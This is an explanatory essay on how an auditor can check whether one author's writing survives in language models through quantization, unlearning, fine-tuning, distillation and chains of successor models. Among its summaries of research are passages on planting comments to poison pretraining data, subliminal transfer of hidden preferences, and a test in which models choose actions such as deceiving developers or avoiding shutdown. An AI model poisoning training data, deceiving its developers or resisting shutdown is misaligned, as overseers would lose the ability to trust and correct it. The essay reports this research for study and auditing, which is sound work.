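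The results in *QUAIL* do not match its claim that the method preserves forgetting at 4 bits. Mishra and Mehreen add a penalty that pushes the model's raw output scores for unwanted text at least a set distance from the original model's. On the news articles, the 4-bit verbatim score was 24.4 without the penalty and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, depending on the settings. The quantized original model scored 36.2. In the setting they single out as a success, the score rose from 26.1 at full precision to 35.0 at 4 bits. Separating the outputs before quantization evidently doesn't ensure that the weight changes are large enough to survive it.

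Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, give a condition that an auditor could recheck after rounding. Their method lowers the probability of each unwanted token until it no longer dominates the likeliest alternatives, and they prove a limit on the chance of reproducing a whole passage. For instance, if the correct token has a probability of at most 50 percent at 29 of 32 positions, random sampling will produce the entire continuation at most once in about 540 million attempts on average. The limit holds only for the weights that were measured, so the probabilities have to be measured again after rounding. It also doesn't apply when a user always takes the most probable token, since a token with a 40 percent probability can still be the model's first choice.

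An author who has asked for removal should therefore have the unlearned model tested at every precision the developer offers and compared with the original model at the same precision. If the developer has released the weights, anyone can quantize them, so the auditor should also try several 4-bit methods. Large systems rarely have a comparison model trained without her work, so the auditor has to use the control passages as the baseline.

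## Checking what survives further training

Further training of a released model can make a contributor's facts and phrases disappear from its answers, even when the new material has nothing to do with her. Rounding changes the weights once, but training keeps changing them, so a test result from one checkpoint may not hold at the next.

### Erased, suppressed or left alone

Further training may erase a trace, suppress it or leave it intact. A suppressed trace no longer affects the model's answers, but enough of it remains in the weights that a little more training can bring it back.

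To tell these outcomes apart, the auditor needs a comparison model that the developer trained without the contributor's material and then put through the same further training. The auditor runs three tests on both models.

| Test | Erased | Suppressed | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as reciting a passage | Same as the comparison model | Same as the comparison model | Same as before |
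| Loss on the old material | Same as the comparison model | Often lower than the comparison model's | Same as before |
| Relearning the old material | No faster than the comparison model | Faster than the comparison model | Nothing to relearn |

Loss can reveal a trace that doesn't show in the model's behaviour. Suppose the model gives the right next word in a passage a probability of 40 percent and a wrong word 45 percent. If it always outputs the most probable word, it will fail to recite the passage. But if the comparison model gives the right word only 2 percent, much of the trace is still there.

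For the relearning test, the auditor trains both models on the old material and counts the steps each needs to reach the same level:

saving = 1 − (steps for the tested model ÷ steps for the comparison model)

If the tested model needs 20 training steps and the comparison model needs 100, the saving is 80 percent. In a stricter version, the auditor trains both models on half of the contributor's passages and tests them on the other half, so the retraining can't supply the answers. If no comparison model exists, the auditor can check whether the tested model learns the contributor's published essays faster than her unpublished ones.

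Researchers who study unlearning have the same problem. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out that a lower score on unwanted material may reflect suppression or general damage to the model. They tested thirteen measures on models that handle both images and text, checking whether each measure could show whether a model had trained on the material, and whether the result held after quantization and relearning. BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences, was the most reliable overall.

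### Behaviour changes first

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied suppression in an artificial language, so they knew exactly what the model had to learn. Each sentence had 16 symbols, produced by four levels of rules. In the main experiment, each symbol could be expanded in six interchangeable ways at every level, like synonyms. The team trained models with 12.6 million weights on this language, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only three of the six ways. The fine-tuning sentences left out the other three, but nothing in the fine-tuning penalised them.

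The missing expressions soon fell from half of the models' generated text to nearly zero. But when those expressions appeared in the prompt, the models still interpreted them correctly and predicted the right continuation. This ability also declined, but only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

Luo and colleagues explain the delay by two kinds of movement in the weights. The new data push some weights consistently in one direction, which changes behaviour. Random differences between batches also jostle the weights, and these movements partly cancel out. With the training method they used,

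distance moved by a consistent push ≈ learning rate × steps

distance moved by random noise ≈ learning rate × √steps

If a developer cuts the learning rate to a tenth, suppression should take 10 times as many steps and erasure 100 times as many. Results at three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003, fitted this pattern. The team also changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing down options that were already very improbable. Erasure continued at the same pace, so it was not just the result of ever stronger suppression. Pulling the weights back towards their original values could prevent erasure, while strong weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, made it happen sooner.

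The relearning results were mixed. After suppression but before erasure, a model relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new model learned them from random weights. The lowest-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a trace is gone. The team ran this test with only one random seed.

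Luo and colleagues found a similar sequence in ordinary language. They trained a model with 34 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens of documents that switched between English and French, then continued training it on English alone. French disappeared from the model's output well before step 100 of the English-only training (about 3.3 million tokens). When they resumed bilingual training from step 100, French returned almost at once. When they resumed from step 1,000 or later, the model took nearly as long to recover French as a model trained only on English took to learn it.

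The English-only model learned French faster than a model with random weights, presumably because the languages have so much in common. Random weights would therefore be the wrong baseline for testing whether a model retains anything from an author's essays, since training on other texts in her language and on her subject can also make a model learn the essays faster.

A whole language leaves a far larger trace than one person's writing. The team saw the same separation only in some cases with two larger models of computer code, which had 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. The experiments show that training can suppress something long before erasing it, but they don't establish how many steps it takes before an author's work is safely gone.

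### Facts that disappear and return

A suppressed fact can also come back without retraining on it. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on invented biographies of 4,000 people until it recalled every fact. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. The team split the possible answers for each kind of fact into two sets, one for each half of the people. The team then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second set.

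Recall of facts about the first half of the people fell to 12 percent. For 86 percent of those facts, however, the model still ranked the right answer above all the others in the first set. It had kept most of what distinguished one person from another, but it now tended to rank answers from the second set higher. As fine-tuning continued on the new people alone, recall of the earlier facts partly returned and then slowly declined. In a version of the model closer to standard designs, recall fell from 100 to 53 percent, rose to 93 and later fell to 75.

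Palit and colleagues separate the change in the model's internal activity into two parts:

change for one old fact = shift common to all the old facts + change specific to that fact

At first, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to make every answer from the second set more probable, whoever the question is about. This shared shift hides the old facts. The model's normalization layers also rescale its internal activity to a standard size, so a large shared shift leaves less room for the details that identify each person. Once the model has learned the new people individually, those details matter more and training partly reverses the shift. Meanwhile, changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the slow final decline. When the team subtracted the shared part of the change from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared.

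They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model that recalled 87 percent of 422 real facts before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on invented people in one experiment and on little-known real products and their manufacturers in another. At each checkpoint, they tested the model, then subtracted the largest single pattern of change from each weight matrix and tested it again.

| New facts | Step | New facts recalled | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the subtraction |
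|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 3% | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 90% | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 46% | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 100% | 55% | 79% |

Subtracting a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. When the new facts were about products, recall of the old facts never recovered during training, but subtracting the common shift restored much of it. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training doesn't remove it. The two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, and the team tested only one pretrained model.

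An auditor should therefore test several checkpoints. If our author was the only source for the name of the port's last harbour pilot, the auditor can also check how the model ranks that name against a hundred other plausible names. The right name may still rank near the top after the model has stopped giving it as its answer. Anyone with the weights from before and after the training can also try the subtraction, which needs no retraining and no copy of her text.

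### Why some models lose more than others

Further training can overwrite more in a model that has little spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6 million weights on mainly English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. The 8-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, at 1,875 tokens per weight, falls between the two, though a limit measured on such small models may not apply to it.

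Marek and colleagues prevented most of the loss with replay, which mixes old material into the new training. The model can generate this material itself. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on its own samples worked about as well as using real pretraining text. Low learning rates also reduced the loss, but required more steps.

These results concern average performance on old text or on general benchmarks. The samples a model generates will rarely include one essayist's passages, so replaying them could preserve the model's general English ability while it forgets her essays. If a developer replays the original corpus with her essays in it, the model is training on them again, and the auditor should no longer treat the new stage as unrelated to her. Developers' records of what they replayed therefore matter as much as the size of the new dataset.

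### Personal details that reappear

The main risk for someone who wants her details gone is that a clean result won't last. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned models on it, mainly GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. They saved the model after every tenth of the training, gave it 25,000 short prompts taken from web text, and searched its output for the addresses.

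Some addresses appeared in the output soon after the model trained on them, disappeared at later checkpoints, and then reappeared. Others first became extractable well after the model had trained on them. The team calls this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization they found. Late in training, such addresses outnumbered those that were extractable immediately by about three to one.

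Some addresses become extractable late in training, and later text containing the same names seems to trigger this. Borkar and colleagues took 177 such addresses, removed passages with matching names from the preceding stretch of training, and ran that stretch again. Only 10 of the addresses were still extractable.

That result needs a baseline, because any change to the training data can alter which addresses a model outputs. In a separate test on four addresses, the team replaced the intervening data with fresh text. The addresses did not become extractable in about 64 percent of the trials, even though the team hadn't deliberately removed any names. The drop after removing matching names was larger, at 94 percent, but not all of it is due to the names.

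As in any extraction test, the auditor needs controls, which here are addresses of the same form that were never in the training data. Borkar and colleagues recommend that audits cover data from every stage of the model's training.

### When one person's removal exposes another

Borkar and colleagues also found that adding some people's details to the training data could make a model reveal more of other people's, by as much as 7.5 times. Removing one person's details could cause the model to memorize someone else's. A developer could therefore retrain a model without one person's data at her request, pass every test for that data, and expose someone who had made no request.

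The definition of a trace covers this effect if f is the number of other people's addresses that a set of prompts extracts. Differential privacy for each person would also limit it.

After a removal, the developer should repeat the extraction test for everyone whose details remain, starting with people who have similar names or addresses. Handling several removal requests in one retraining run, as CNIL permits, saves money but makes it harder to tell which removal exposed another person's details.

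### Two results on values

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether a preference learned in pretraining survives post-training.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model on text about AI systems changes how it behaves when it takes the role of one. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One version was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were each trained on the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens, or 1 percent, of documents written by language models, which showed AI systems behaving well in one version and badly in the other.

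The test described situations such as designing a successor and asked the model to choose between two actions. The misaligned action might involve deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the rates of choosing it were:

| Training text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
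| Added documents on bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents on good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time in the covered scenarios, while the version with good examples chose it 9 percent of the time. This gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training, though the prompts used before and after were different.

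The version trained with bad examples ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to correct. The effect of training data can therefore reverse after post-training, and a writer who argues for a position could leave a model less inclined to it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines text that strangers might plant in public comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4 percent of a sample of crawled web pages. They estimate that about 4 percent of comments planted on such pages would survive text extraction and filtering, or 0.13 percent of attempts across all pages. Someone who posts thousands of comments would probably get some into a corpus.

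To measure the effect on a model, the team wrote short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights from scratch, mixing in 40 of these texts for one pair of companies at a time. The texts made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the training tokens. The team then checked whether each model gave 20 other statements a higher probability when they named the favoured company instead of its rival.

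The planted texts shifted this preference by similar amounts at every model size. After instruction tuning on examples without the planted material, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 percent.

### What could explain the difference

The amount of added text is the most obvious difference. At 40 training tokens per weight, the planted texts totaled between 26,000 and 52 million tokens, depending on the model and the share. Tice and colleagues added at least a hundred times as much. But the amount alone can't explain the pattern Graf and colleagues found, because at the same share, their largest model trained on 20 times as many planted tokens as their smallest and kept less of the effect.

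Variety may matter more. At the highest share, the largest model must have trained on the same 40 short texts thousands of times each. Tice and colleagues had about 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 scenarios, ranging from news articles to science fiction. The documents for a single scenario totaled about 2 million tokens, roughly three quarters of everything our author has published.

The traits also differed in breadth. Behaving well as an AI system applies to thousands of situations, and the effect extended to scenarios the added documents didn't cover. A preference for one carmaker is much narrower. However, Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 3,000 documents to instill concern for animals, which is also a broad trait, and it lost its advantage under unrelated instruction tuning. A broad trait may need a lot of supporting text to last.

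The direction of post-training might explain the difference, but the amount doesn't, since Tice and colleagues used preference pairs as well as example answers. Training a model to be a helpful and harmless assistant could reinforce text about well-behaved AI systems but not text about Citroën. The reversal in the version with bad examples fits this explanation. But the safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, and misalignment rose slightly after post-training in the version with good examples, so the reinforcement can't have been strong.

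The measures also differ. Tice and colleagues had the model choose between two options, and included multiple-choice questions in both midtraining and post-training, which may have made the answers more stable. Graf and colleagues compared probabilities and counted which company had the higher one. That count would stay the same if instruction tuning reduced a strong preference to a slight one, but a small further change could then reverse the preference. The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining* cover different prompt wordings, not repeated training runs.

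Quantity and variety together seem the most likely explanation, but neither study varied them separately. A direct test would train models of the same size on either a few documents or many different ones, repeated so that the total number of tokens is the same. It would do this for both a narrow and a broad preference. Every model would then get the same post-training and take both kinds of test.

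Our author's situation is closer to that of the commenters than to that of Tice and colleagues. Her essays total 2.7 million tokens, about the number of planted tokens that the smallest model trained on at the highest planted share. But her share of a 15-trillion-token corpus is less than a fiftieth of the lowest share that Graf and colleagues tested. Her essays are more varied than 40 repeated comments, which may help them persist.

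The low retention figures measure only behaviour, so they also don't show that instruction tuning erased the preference. An auditor could check whether it did by running the relearning test on both the tuned model and one pretrained without the planted texts.

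## Checking what passes to a successor model

If a successor starts from new random weights, it inherits nothing directly from the old model's weights, but a contributor can still affect it in three ways. The developer may train the successor on the same corpus, including her essays. The developer may instead train it on the old model's outputs, which makes the old model a teacher and the successor a student. Or the successor may come at the end of a long chain of models, each trained on the previous one's outputs, with her writing used only at the start.

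Developers often combine the first two routes, so an auditor has to separate them. For any behaviour f of the successor,

effect through the teacher = (f when only the teacher trained on her material) − (f when neither model did)

effect through the corpus = (f when only the successor trained on her material) − (f when neither model did)

If both models trained on her material, the total effect can be smaller than the sum of these two, because the successor may learn the same thing twice.

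### A new model trained on the same corpus

Two models trained on the same text can memorize different parts of it. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on the same million passages of web text. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

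Models in the same family memorized largely the same passages. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights memorized 96 percent of the passages that the 1-billion-weight model had memorized, and the 12-billion-weight model memorized about 80 percent of those that the 1.4-billion-weight model had. The team found no overlap between families. Almost the same passages were repetitive and easy to compress for all three families, and all three tended to memorize such passages, but each memorized different ones. The team attributes this to differences in design, such as how each family divides text into tokens.

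A complete lack of overlap is hard to take at face value. The large OLMo-2 model memorized 8.9 percent of the passages and the large Qwen-3 model 3.45 percent, so two random selections of those sizes would share about 3,000 passages out of a million. Models that tend to memorize the same kind of text should share more. The different tokenizers may have cut the web pages into passages at different points, so the models may not have been tested on exactly the same passages.

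The auditor should test all the author's passages on the successor, not just those the old model could recite. A successor from another family might recite none of the passages its predecessor did and still have memorized others. The developer may also have changed the corpus since training the old model, for example with a stricter quality filter, so the auditor has to check again whether the author's pages are in it.

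### What a student memorizes

Distillation has two main kinds. In soft distillation, the student trains to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token at each point in a text. In hard distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it as it would on any other text.

Borkar and colleagues compared three models in each family: a large teacher, a small student trained by soft distillation, and a model of the student's size fine-tuned directly on the text. The table shows the share of the million passages that each memorized.

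| Model | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 8.9% | 3.45% |
| Small model, trained directly | 0.17% | 0.4% | 0.86% |
| Student | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

The students memorized less than half as much as the directly trained models, and they also predicted new text better. The difference probably comes from the training target. If the teacher gives the true next word a probability of 60 percent, soft distillation trains the small model towards 60 percent, whereas direct training pushes it towards 100 percent, even in a passage it could not otherwise predict.

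The Pythia student mostly memorized passages that are easy to memorize. It memorized 706 passages, and both the teacher and the directly trained model had also memorized 676 of them. These passages were highly compressible, unlike the odd names and figures that distinguish one author's work.

The teacher had also memorized 1,955 passages that the directly trained model had not. The student memorized only 18 of these, or 0.9 percent. Such passages made up a larger share of what the student memorized in the other model families, at 13 percent for OLMo-2 and 27 percent for Qwen-3, compared with under 3 percent for Pythia.

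These results do not show what happens to a person's work when it reaches the student only through the teacher, because the student trained on the same million passages. The team's hard-distillation experiment comes closer to testing this. They gave the Pythia teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it write the rest, and trained a student on the result. This student received the true continuation only for the roughly 3,300 passages that the teacher could recite. It memorized about 720 of them, or 22 percent. These memorized passages included 50 of the 1,955 that the directly trained model had not memorized, about 2.7 times as many as with soft distillation.

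But the openings still came from the original text. If the developer's prompts never lead the teacher to reproduce our author's sentences, a student trained by hard distillation won't see them in the teacher's outputs and can't memorize them from there.

Borkar and colleagues contrast their results with a study of machine translation by Dankers and Raunak (2025), in which students typically did inherit what their teachers had memorized. Those students trained on their teachers' translations, which is a form of hard distillation. The increase from 18 to 50 passages also suggests that hard distillation passes on more memorized text, but 50 is still a small share of 1,955, so the task or the data probably matters too.

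The exact training method also greatly affects how much training text a model reproduces. Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 10,000 instructions and responses. A model with 760 million weights reproduced 52 percent of the tested responses after direct training and 47 percent after ordinary soft distillation. It reproduced only 9 percent after a variant of distillation that penalises the student for assigning high probability to text that the teacher gives low probability. An auditor who knows only that a developer distilled a model therefore can't predict how much text the student retains.

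Both studies mainly examined fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues also ran an early test on part of Pythia's pretraining data. The teacher memorized 1.57 percent of the passages, the ordinary model 0.27 percent and the student 0.06 percent. The student memorized the least even though it trained on the data five times and the ordinary model only once.

To isolate the teacher's effect, a developer would remove the author's material from the student's corpus and from the prompts, then train students from two teachers, one trained with her work and one without it. This test could well find an effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) cites work by Behrens and Zdeborová (2026) in which distillation passed on information about memorized examples that the student had never trained on.

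### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

A student can acquire a preference from outputs that never mention it, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues discovered it, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, followed the same procedure:

1. Instruct a model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. This is the teacher.
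2. Discard any output that refers to cats.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the instruction. This is the student.
4. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student develops a preference for cats, even though it trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. The effect appears mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model.

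### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that a single, very small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. This is the theorem as restated in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

A simplified version of the argument starts with d, the small change that separates the teacher's weights from the starting weights it shares with the student. Let J be the table of slopes that records how much each output changes as each weight moves. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J × d. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

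student's step = rate × Jᵀ × J × d

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this step by d shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

d · student's step = rate × (length of J × d)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher. The result is zero only if the teacher's change didn't affect these outputs.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the numbers it generates depend on the first weight plus half the second. The instruction to love cats has the same effect as raising the first weight by 0.2, so the teacher's numbers are 0.2 higher than the student's. One training step to reduce this gap might raise the student's first weight by 0.02 and its second by 0.01. If a preference for cats depends on the first weight, the student now likes cats slightly more. In a model with different starting weights, the first weight might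 have nothing to do with cats, so training on the same numbers would not change how much it likes them.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving this way over many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using small image classifiers with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained on pictures of digits. A student with the same starting weights then trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised 55 percent of real digits on average, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

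The student's training steps were almost unrelated to the steps that would have taught it digits directly. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, their average similarity was 0.0075. But the two agreed slightly in 78 percent of steps. When the researchers removed the shared part from each step, digit recognition fell to 10 percent, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the student learned digits through this slight agreement, though only in a very small network.

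### One direction inside the model

In language models, Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect to a single steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when someone adds it to the model's internal activity. They calculated the teacher's vector as

steering vector = average activity with the instruction to love cats − average activity with a neutral instruction

Fine-tuning on the numbers shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction as the teacher's vector. Students acquired almost none of the preference when the team removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, but they still acquired it when the team used the vector in place of the instruction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its preference, so this direction explains much but not all of the effect.

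The vector changes what the teacher writes about animals and slightly changes which numbers it writes, in a way specific to that model. Filtering out references to cats doesn't remove these changes to the numbers, so a student with the same starting weights can still learn the vector. Another model represents cats by a different direction, which would explain why the preference rarely passes between models.

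### When the preference doesn't pass

Subliminal learning is fragile. For four of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues could not produce the preference in the original model by adding the steering vector, and students didn't acquire it from the numbers either. Students acquired preferences when the team trained small additional matrices, but not when it trained all the weights. Training with the simplest algorithm also failed, although Blank and colleagues mention other researchers who made it work by adjusting the settings. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which the preference disappeared when the student was tested with a different standing instruction from the one used in training.

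Training data can carry a preference even when one student model fails to learn it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method that searches for the instruction that best explains a teacher's number sequences. In 18 of 20 attempts, it produced an instruction that named the animal the teacher preferred. The method also worked on data from which students had failed to learn the preference, and some of those students did learn it when they were trained differently. The paper also cites work in which a preference passed between different models when the teacher's prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

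The student may also acquire a slightly different preference from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers 30 preferences in each of 30 experimental settings. In 678 of the 900 cases, the student's probability of naming some other option rose by a larger factor than its probability of naming the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green more than emerald.

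### What this means for one person's values

These experiments don't show that an essayist's values pass to a student through unrelated data. Each teacher had one strong preference, usually because of an instruction that applied to everything it wrote, whereas one person's essays may shift a model's views only slightly. The theorem gives the direction of the student's step but no minimum size, so the effect of a small shift in the teacher could be too small to detect in the student.

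It also matters when the author's work entered training. Subliminal learning passes on only the differences between the teacher and the starting weights it shares with the student. If her essays were in the pretraining data for that starting model, the student already has whatever the model learned from them. Subliminal learning is more relevant to someone whose essays or ratings were used only in the teacher's later training. If the successor starts from new weights, her values would probably have to reach it through answers that express them.

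The student might also learn a more common position in place of an unusual one. For example, an argument for protecting crabs could become general sympathy for animals, much as emerald became green in Zhao and Zhong's study. This is only an analogy, because they studied colours, cities, animals and trees, not moral positions.

An auditor can test for such an effect by taking two teachers, one trained with her material and one without, and training students from the same starting weights on unrelated outputs of each. The auditor should then ask the students about neighbouring positions as well as hers. Egan and colleagues search for a trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune copies of one model on several kinds of data from the same teacher, then look for a weight change that is nearly the same in every copy. The method recovered animal preferences, but it can't show which contributor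 gave the teacher a trait.

### How a chain loses rare views

In a chain of models, a rare view can disappear by chance. Suppose one in a million of a model's documents expresses it, and the developer samples a million documents to train the next model. The probability that none of them expresses the view is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37 percent

If the sample contains no document expressing the view and the next model trains on nothing else, that model has no example of the view to learn from. A sample with one or more such documents would lead the next model to express the view at the rate it appears in the sample. The table shows how often the view would be lost if every model reproduced the shares in its training data exactly and every round used a million documents.

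| Documents per million at the start | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 5 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

This calculation assumes no bias against the view. Its average share across many chains stays the same, because it becomes more common in the few chains where it survives. Larger samples make the view less likely to disappear. With ten million documents instead of one million, a view held in one document per million would have less than a 0.01 percent chance of disappearing in the first round.

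Sampling settings can greatly speed up the loss. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that a low temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens even likelier, removes rare material from generated text. A temperature of 0.7 raises the odds between two tokens to the power of 1/0.7. If a view depended on one choice between two tokens and started with a 1 percent chance, its share would fall to 0.14 percent after one round and 0.008 percent after two.

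Researchers call this kind of deterioration model collapse. The term covers several effects of training on earlier models' outputs, including loss of quality and variety.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

Whether a chain collapses depends largely on whether the developer keeps the original data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates two earlier results for a very simple model, which fits a bell curve to its data and draws new samples from it. If each round's samples replace the previous data, the curve eventually shrinks to a single point. Its centre also wanders, and after 100 rounds of 100 samples each, the root-mean-square movement of the centre is as large as the original standard deviation.

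If the developer instead adds each round's samples to all the earlier data, the average variance settles at

original variance × sin(π/√n) ÷ (π/√n)

With 100 samples per round, this is about 98 percent of the original. Accumulation keeps old sampling noise, because every chance excess or gap in an earlier sample stays in the training data. But the samples from round t are only 1/(t + 1) of the pool when they are added, so each round's noise shifts the pool less than the previous round's did, and the combined effect on the centre stays limited.

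Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) accept in *Position* that catastrophic collapse in experiments often results from replacing all the data. They argue that less common viewpoints are still at risk, because models could become narrower without writing gibberish. They cite an estimate that generated content made up roughly 30 percent of the internet in 2025, so a developer who collects new web pages may extend a chain unintentionally. They also warn that tools for removing machine-written text could discard authentic but unusual writing. Their paper is an argument, and they acknowledge that the situation may be better in practice than small experiments suggest.

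Accumulation helps our author only if the original data include her essays. Other people's writing can keep a model's output varied without preserving anything particular to her.

### When selection removes variety

Accumulation may not prevent collapse if the developer also filters each round's samples by a narrow standard. Qiao and colleagues added a filter to the bell-curve model that keeps only the samples closest to a target. They prove that the curve then shrinks onto the target, because the original data stay in the pool but make up a smaller share of it as it grows. Variety falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

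Qiao and colleagues were mainly concerned with hospitals and banks that check generated data against only their own records. Their proof assumes normally distributed data and a filter with a single local target, so it doesn't predict how fast a language model would collapse. But the risk also applies when a developer uses one model to grade the documents that train the next, because a grader with narrow quality criteria could discard the same unusual writing every time.

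Suppose a filter accepts documents that express a certain view half as often as other documents. In a chain without real data, the filter halves the odds of the view every round. A view that started in 10 percent of documents would fall to about one in 9,000 after ten rounds. Chance can make a view more or less common, but a filter like this always makes it less common.

Fresh real data can set a floor. Let r be the share of each round's training data that is real and unfiltered, and let k be how often the filter accepts generated documents with the view, relative to others. For a rare view,

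share of its original level that remains ≈ r ÷ (1 − (1 − r) × k)

If a fifth of the data is real and k is one half, the view settles at a third of its original level. This result holds only if the view stays as common in the real data as it was at the start.

### A stable count can hide a loss

A model may mention a subject as often as before while producing less of what is most typical of it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained small image generators on pictures of clothing for six rounds, mixing real pictures with the previous generator's output. After the sixth round, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share.

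The researchers had added noise to some of the generated pictures before retraining. The noise caused the classifier to count other items as bags and scattered the typical bags away from their centre. Similarly, a chain of language models could keep mentioning our author's fishing port while losing what she reported about it. Counting mentions would not reveal this loss, so the auditor should test for her specific claims.

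Running many complete chains takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues measured how a model responds to one round of training and used the results to predict the risk after six. In nine of ten tests on simple two-dimensional data, the predicted risk was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. In the tenth, where the model's behaviour kept changing from round to round, the error was 16 points. We can't yet assume the method would work as well for language models.

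### How values could drift

In recursive self-distillation, each model trains the next on its own answers, usually after some form of scoring. Even a fair-looking rule can shift values if the effect compounds. In the earlier example, raters split 60/40 between answers A and B, and at a β of 1 the trained model also split 60/40. Suppose the developer now takes that model as the new starting point and trains again with the same reward and the same β. The odds of A are multiplied by 1.5 again:

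odds of A to B after k rounds = starting odds × 1.5^k

From equal starting odds, the split is 69/31 after two rounds, 88/12 after five and 98/2 after ten. The ten rounds together produce the same result as one round at a β of 0.1. The preference of the 40 percent almost disappears, although no single round looks drastic. If the developer penalises movement away from the original model, rather than the latest one, in every round, the best split stays at 60/40 however many rounds there are.

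The scores could also change from round to round, particularly if an older model supplies them instead of human raters. Sampling noise adds random movement, as it does to the centre of the bell curve. If every model in the chain starts from the same weights, subliminal learning could pass on preferences that the developer never scored. Xie and Hu write that researchers still need to study whether such traits persist through several rounds of distillation. The arithmetic therefore shows how values could drift but does not predict how fast they do in practice.

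### Auditing a replacement

The auditor first needs the developer's records of the successor's starting weights, its corpus, the models that wrote or graded its training data, and the prompts those models received. Without them, the auditor can detect the author's ideas in the successor by testing it but can't tell how they got there.

If the successor trained on her essays directly, the auditor can use the ordinary tests for stored text and influence. If the successor is a student trained on a teacher's outputs, the auditor needs the comparison between two teachers. In the strictest version, the auditor also removes reposts and close paraphrases of her work from the student's training data.

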